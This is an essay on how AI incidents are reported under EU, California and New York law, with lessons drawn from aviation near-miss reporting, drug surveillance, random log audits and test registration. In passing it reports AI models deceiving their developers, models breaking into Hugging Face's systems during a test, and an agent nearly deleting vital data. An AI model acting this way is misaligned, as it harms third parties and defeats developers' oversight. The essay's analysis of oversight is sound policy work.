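Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that score credit applications, to report serious incidents. The deadline runs from the day the provider learns of the incident, and the first report may be incomplete. The duty formally took effect on August 2, 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed the rules that define high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those rules apply, the duty probably covers few systems.

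Even after those dates, the reports will leave out many systems. A high-risk system already on the market will be exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental-rights law. Manufacturers report deaths and injuries under separate medical-device rules, so counting only Article 73 reports would make medical AI look safer than it is.

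The other European duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice accept reporting deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harms. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under the two European duties go to different bodies, and that nobody has to combine or publish them.

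The American laws apply to developers of *frontier models*, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. Two of these cover death or injury, resulting either from loss of control of a model or from theft of, or tampering with, its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The third covers a catastrophe, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

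The deadlines also start at different points. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, New York's 72-hour period begins once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. New York's new oversight office can also add reporting requirements without a new law.

Many events that matter for safety fall below these thresholds.

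| Event | American state laws | EU duties |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Reportable under the code |
| A credit-scoring model penalises certain postcodes | Not reportable | Reportable from December 2027 if it breaches rights law |
| A cloned voice tricks a company out of $25 million | Not reportable | Perhaps, if a covered model was involved |
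| A safeguard stops an agent from deleting vital data | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| A model deceives its developer in a test meant to provoke deception | Not reportable | Not reportable unless serious harm follows |

### Failures during testing

The state laws don't exempt an incident just because it happened in a test. The only exception is in the deception category, which leaves out tests designed to provoke the behaviour. New York requires reports to state whether an incident involved internal use, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Yet when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, California received no mandatory report. A state official told lawmakers in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta also fell outside the law.

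Arnold and Llerena explain that nobody was injured and the damage was limited, which rules out three categories. The fourth applies only if the models deceived OpenAI and the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Both are hard to establish without an investigation, so a company may not know that it must report an incident until it has done the investigation that the report should prompt.

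European law is less clear. The AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research (amended text in Osborne Clarke, 2026), and it generally exempts testing before release. The research exemption is unlikely to cover a company testing a model it plans to sell, but lawyers can argue about whether the testing exemption covers a test that damages a third party's computers.

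California's first yearly report is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If it lists no incidents, that would not show that frontier models had a safe year, since the break-ins of 2026 would be missing from it. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can't check, because the California Legislature exempted the individual reports from the state's public records law.

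Every three months, large developers must also send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Officials could learn about some test failures from these summaries, but the summaries are confidential as well.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had earlier opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and failed safeguards even when nobody is hurt. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, likewise says that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

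Lower reporting thresholds would capture far more events. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. A rule limited to major harm would have missed almost all of these incidents. But if the threshold is too low, the agency may receive more reports than it can read.

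A reporting rule's precise wording matters as much as its threshold. Some American states used to exempt encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, so companies didn't report thefts of encrypted data even when the encryption key was stolen too. Wei and Heim cite Kesari, who found that complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

No reporting law can make a company disclose what it hasn't noticed, so developers with better monitoring will still look more dangerous.

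### Confidential reporting in aviation

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects accounts of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates these workers and funds the system, but the space agency NASA runs it. NASA cannot punish anyone in the industry, and its staff remove names and other identifying details before a report enters the database.

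The FAA may not use these reports to enforce its rules, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension for a person who sent NASA a report within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of qualification, and if the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.

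The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim attribute its success to these protections and to the FAA's early efforts to involve the industry. But NASA warns database users that the reports are voluntary and subject to self-reporting biases, so their number can't show how common a problem is.

Immunity also affects which mistakes people report. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has more to gain from reporting the error if a controller saw it. Suppose controllers see 1,000 such errors and miss another 1,000, and pilots report 40% of the errors that were seen and 5% of those that were missed. The database will then hold 400 seen errors and 50 missed ones, even though both kinds are equally common. The 50 missed errors may be more useful, because no other record contains them.

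The system is hard to copy. American railways have a similar one, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as airlines do, because they compete fiercely and have almost no unions to help run such a scheme.

AI workers also need different protection than pilots do. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, whereas an engineer at an AI company is more likely to fear being fired or sued by the employer. Immunity granted by a regulator would not help with either. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but amendments removed contractors from this protection (California State Assembly, 2025), and contractors run some of the tests. Anonymity is also harder to preserve. There are thousands of airline pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a detailed account of a failure may reveal where it happened.

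### Active surveillance of drugs

The FDA, the American drug regulator, uses two kinds of record to monitor drugs after approval. Patients and health workers can report suspected side effects, and manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. These reports can reveal a danger that nobody expected, but most reactions go unreported and the reports don't show how many people took the drug. The FDA's *Sentinel* system instead searches insurance claims and medical records to find who took a drug and who later became ill, whether or not anybody suspected a connection.

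After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding, more than for warfarin, the older alternative. *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013) used Sentinel's pilot programme to compare new users of the two drugs, and found less bleeding with dabigatran. Per 100,000 days of use, there were 0.8 cases of bleeding in the skull with dabigatran and 2.4 with warfarin. For bleeding in the stomach and intestines, the rates were 1.6 and 3.5. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding, so they had less reason to report it.

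Those rates were not adjusted for differences between the patients. In 2014 the FDA published a study of more than 134,000 older patients that did adjust for them. It confirmed that dabigatran caused less bleeding in the skull, but found 28% more major bleeding in the stomach and intestines. Active surveillance had removed a reporting bias, but a fair comparison still required similar groups of patients.

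Sentinel's design could suit AI companies because it lets insurers and hospitals keep their own data. The FDA sends each of them the same program, and they return totals rather than patients' records. AI developers could similarly run one shared program on their own logs and return the number of conversations and the number with a defined harm. The EU's rules already require providers to monitor their systems after release, though Mengesha and colleagues note that they don't specify how to analyse the results. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by September 2027, which would be a chance to agree on definitions.

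Developers' logs are less likely than medical records to capture harm, because a chatbot's developer rarely learns what a user did after bad advice, while an insurer usually learns that a patient went to hospital with a bleed. Surveillance also detects only the kinds of harm that somebody has chosen to look for, so finding new kinds would still require voluntary reports.

### Random audits of logs

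The log searches of 2026 looked for a known type of incident. In a random audit, reviewers instead examine randomly chosen transcripts, so they can estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. They can also find harms that users never noticed or never connected with AI.

Finding rare behaviour requires a large sample. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of transcripts and reviewers recognise a share s of the cases they read, they need to read about 3/(ps) transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one case, by the rule of three. For a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 transcripts, that is about 300,000 transcripts if reviewers catch every case and 375,000 if they catch 80%. An audit of 3,000 transcripts would have only a 3% chance of finding it, even if reviewers caught every case.

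Measuring a rate also takes many more transcripts than finding one case. To estimate the same rate to within about 20%, reviewers who catch 80% of cases would need to find nearly 100, which would mean reviewing around 12 million transcripts.

Reading 375,000 transcripts at five minutes each would take 16 people a year. If software cost one cent per transcript, it could do the first reading for $3,750. If it caught 80% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 1,000, it would flag an average of three real cases and 375 false alarms. One person could check these in about four working days.

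Companies can further reduce the number of transcripts they review by concentrating on suspicious ones. Suppose existing monitoring flags 1% of transcripts, including 90% of the harmful ones. A random sample of about 4,200 flagged transcripts would then give reviewers a 95% chance of finding a harmful one. They would need to sample about 3.7 million unflagged transcripts to have the same chance of finding one that the monitoring missed. But a company that audits only flagged transcripts will never learn how much its monitoring misses.

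Privacy is a serious objection, because people tell chatbots about their health, their families and their employers' secrets. A company can limit the intrusion by screening conversations with software on its own computers, showing human reviewers only what the software flags and giving outside auditors only the totals. In the example above, reviewers would read one conversation in 1,000. Removing names also helps, but removing too much context can hide the harm.

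Audits also leave out use that nobody logs. Under some business customers' contracts, the developer keeps no transcripts, and people can run open-weight models on their own machines. If the 70% of use that is logged has one harm per 100,000 conversations and the other 30% has five, the true rate is 2.2 per 100,000, more than double what a perfect audit would find. To prevent deliberate selection, an outside auditor should choose the sample, and only after the logs are complete.

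### Registering tests in advance

Trial registers in medicine revealed how selectively drug companies published their results, and a similar register could do the same for AI developers. Before a developer saw any results, it would record the model version, the prompts, the number of attempts at each prompt, the scoring method and the main outcome it planned to measure. It would then have to report the result of every registered test by a deadline, including any that it stopped early.

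The developer in the earlier example ran ten suites of 100 prompts and published only the cleanest. With a register, readers would see all ten suites instead of a single clean result. If there were perhaps ten failures in the 1,000 prompts, readers could estimate a failure rate of 1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%.

As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to require such a register for AI safety tests. California and New York require large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. But a summary need not list every test, and a developer can decide what to emphasise after seeing the results.

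A developer that wants to keep its prompts secret can register a cryptographic fingerprint of them, a short code that reveals nothing about the prompts but would change if anyone altered the list. Creative red-teaming is harder to register because testers adapt as they go. The developer could instead register the number of testers, the hours available and the rule for stopping, and then report on the campaign as a whole.

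A developer could also cheat by running a test privately and registering it only if the result looked good. An auditor could detect this by comparing the register with the logs of the developer's test runs. Enforcement also matters. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found in 2020 that only 41% of the clinical trials covered by an American reporting law had posted their results on time.

### When better reporting makes things look worse

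A new reporting system, like a burst of media attention, can raise the number of recorded harms while actual harm is falling. In the example below, the old method records 10% of harms and the new one records 40%.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that happen | 1,000 | 800 |
| Recorded by the old method | 100 | 80 |
| Recorded by the new method | – | 320 |

Harm fell by a fifth from the first year to the second, but anyone who compares only the figures of 100 and 320 will think it more than tripled. A politician might then blame the reporting law, and a company that had just improved its monitoring might regret doing so.

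The remedy is to run both methods side by side for at least a year. Here the new method records four times as many harms as the old one, so the first year's 100 would correspond to about 400 on the new scale. On a chart, the old line should end and a new one begin, with a note giving the date and describing the change. Analysts should calculate the ratio separately for each level of severity, because the new method may record many more minor harms but few additional deaths.

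The overlap can mislead if people stop using the old channel. If half of those who would have gone to a journalist go to the regulator instead, the old method will record 40 harms in the second year, and the ratio will appear to be eight instead of four. A similar problem arises when more participants join. If five companies report in the first year and 15 in the second, the trend among the original five is more informative than the total.

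### Objections to collecting more

Companies worry most about legal liability. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that the companies best able to understand AI failures are also the most reluctant to document them, because courts can order them to hand over the documents. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.

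Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit, replies in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that a company which reports incidents and learns from them has evidence that it acted responsibly. That is true only if the company fixes what it finds, because one that recorded a danger and did nothing would be worse off in court. Her argument therefore won't reassure every legal department.

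Legal protection for reports would probably help. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. American law already protects certain analyses that hospitals prepare for safety organisations, but courts can still obtain the patient's medical record. A similar rule for AI could protect a company's report but not its logs, so victims could still use the logs to prove their case.

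Security concerns can justify publishing a report late, but not keeping it from a regulator. Ben Colman, who runs a deepfake detection company, told Bloomberg Government that when companies hide breaches, only the attackers know about them.

Reporting can also become too burdensome. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned in the same article that sweeping rules can produce information of little use. American cybersecurity is a bad precedent, with at least 45 reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief initial notice for urgent incidents and periodic reports for the rest, so that engineers can deal with the problem before they write about it.

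The hardest objection to answer is that reporting rules discourage candour. Companies that fear lawsuits sometimes keep fewer records, and a developer that must report whatever its risk assessments reveal has a reason to assess less. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring a minimum standard of assessment. Random audits would also help, because they can expose failures that a company chose not to record. Fines for failing to report also need to be large enough to deter companies. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for the large developers it applies to, since they all earn more than $500 million.

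### Where companies and governments could start

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make products safer fairly soon, but it would add little to the public record because the incidents would stay inside the company.

McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, where they have decades of experience and companies are used to cooperating. This is politically realistic, but it would widen an existing gap, because security incidents would become better documented while unfair credit decisions and dependence on chatbots would remain hard to see. McGregor therefore asks governments to label such data as *security* incidents, so that nobody mistakes them for a record of all AI harm. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), slides for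 a US government workshop, McGregor adds that governments use a great deal of AI and so have their own reasons to collect reports of accidents and malfunctions. They could start with their own systems without waiting for companies to agree.

Other proposals combine several reporting channels from the start. *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends mandatory, voluntary and public reporting under shared definitions, with an independent agency to investigate major incidents. The Future Society would make reporting mandatory for events such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, and voluntary for near misses.

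A hybrid system would also suit capture-recapture better than the news databases do, because companies, workers and the public miss incidents for different reasons. But all three channels depend on somebody noticing the harm, and none measures exposure. For common harms, random audits can find cases that nobody noticed and also measure exposure. Even millions of transcripts may contain no case of a very rare harm, so compulsory near-miss reports and independent investigations are likely to reveal more about those.
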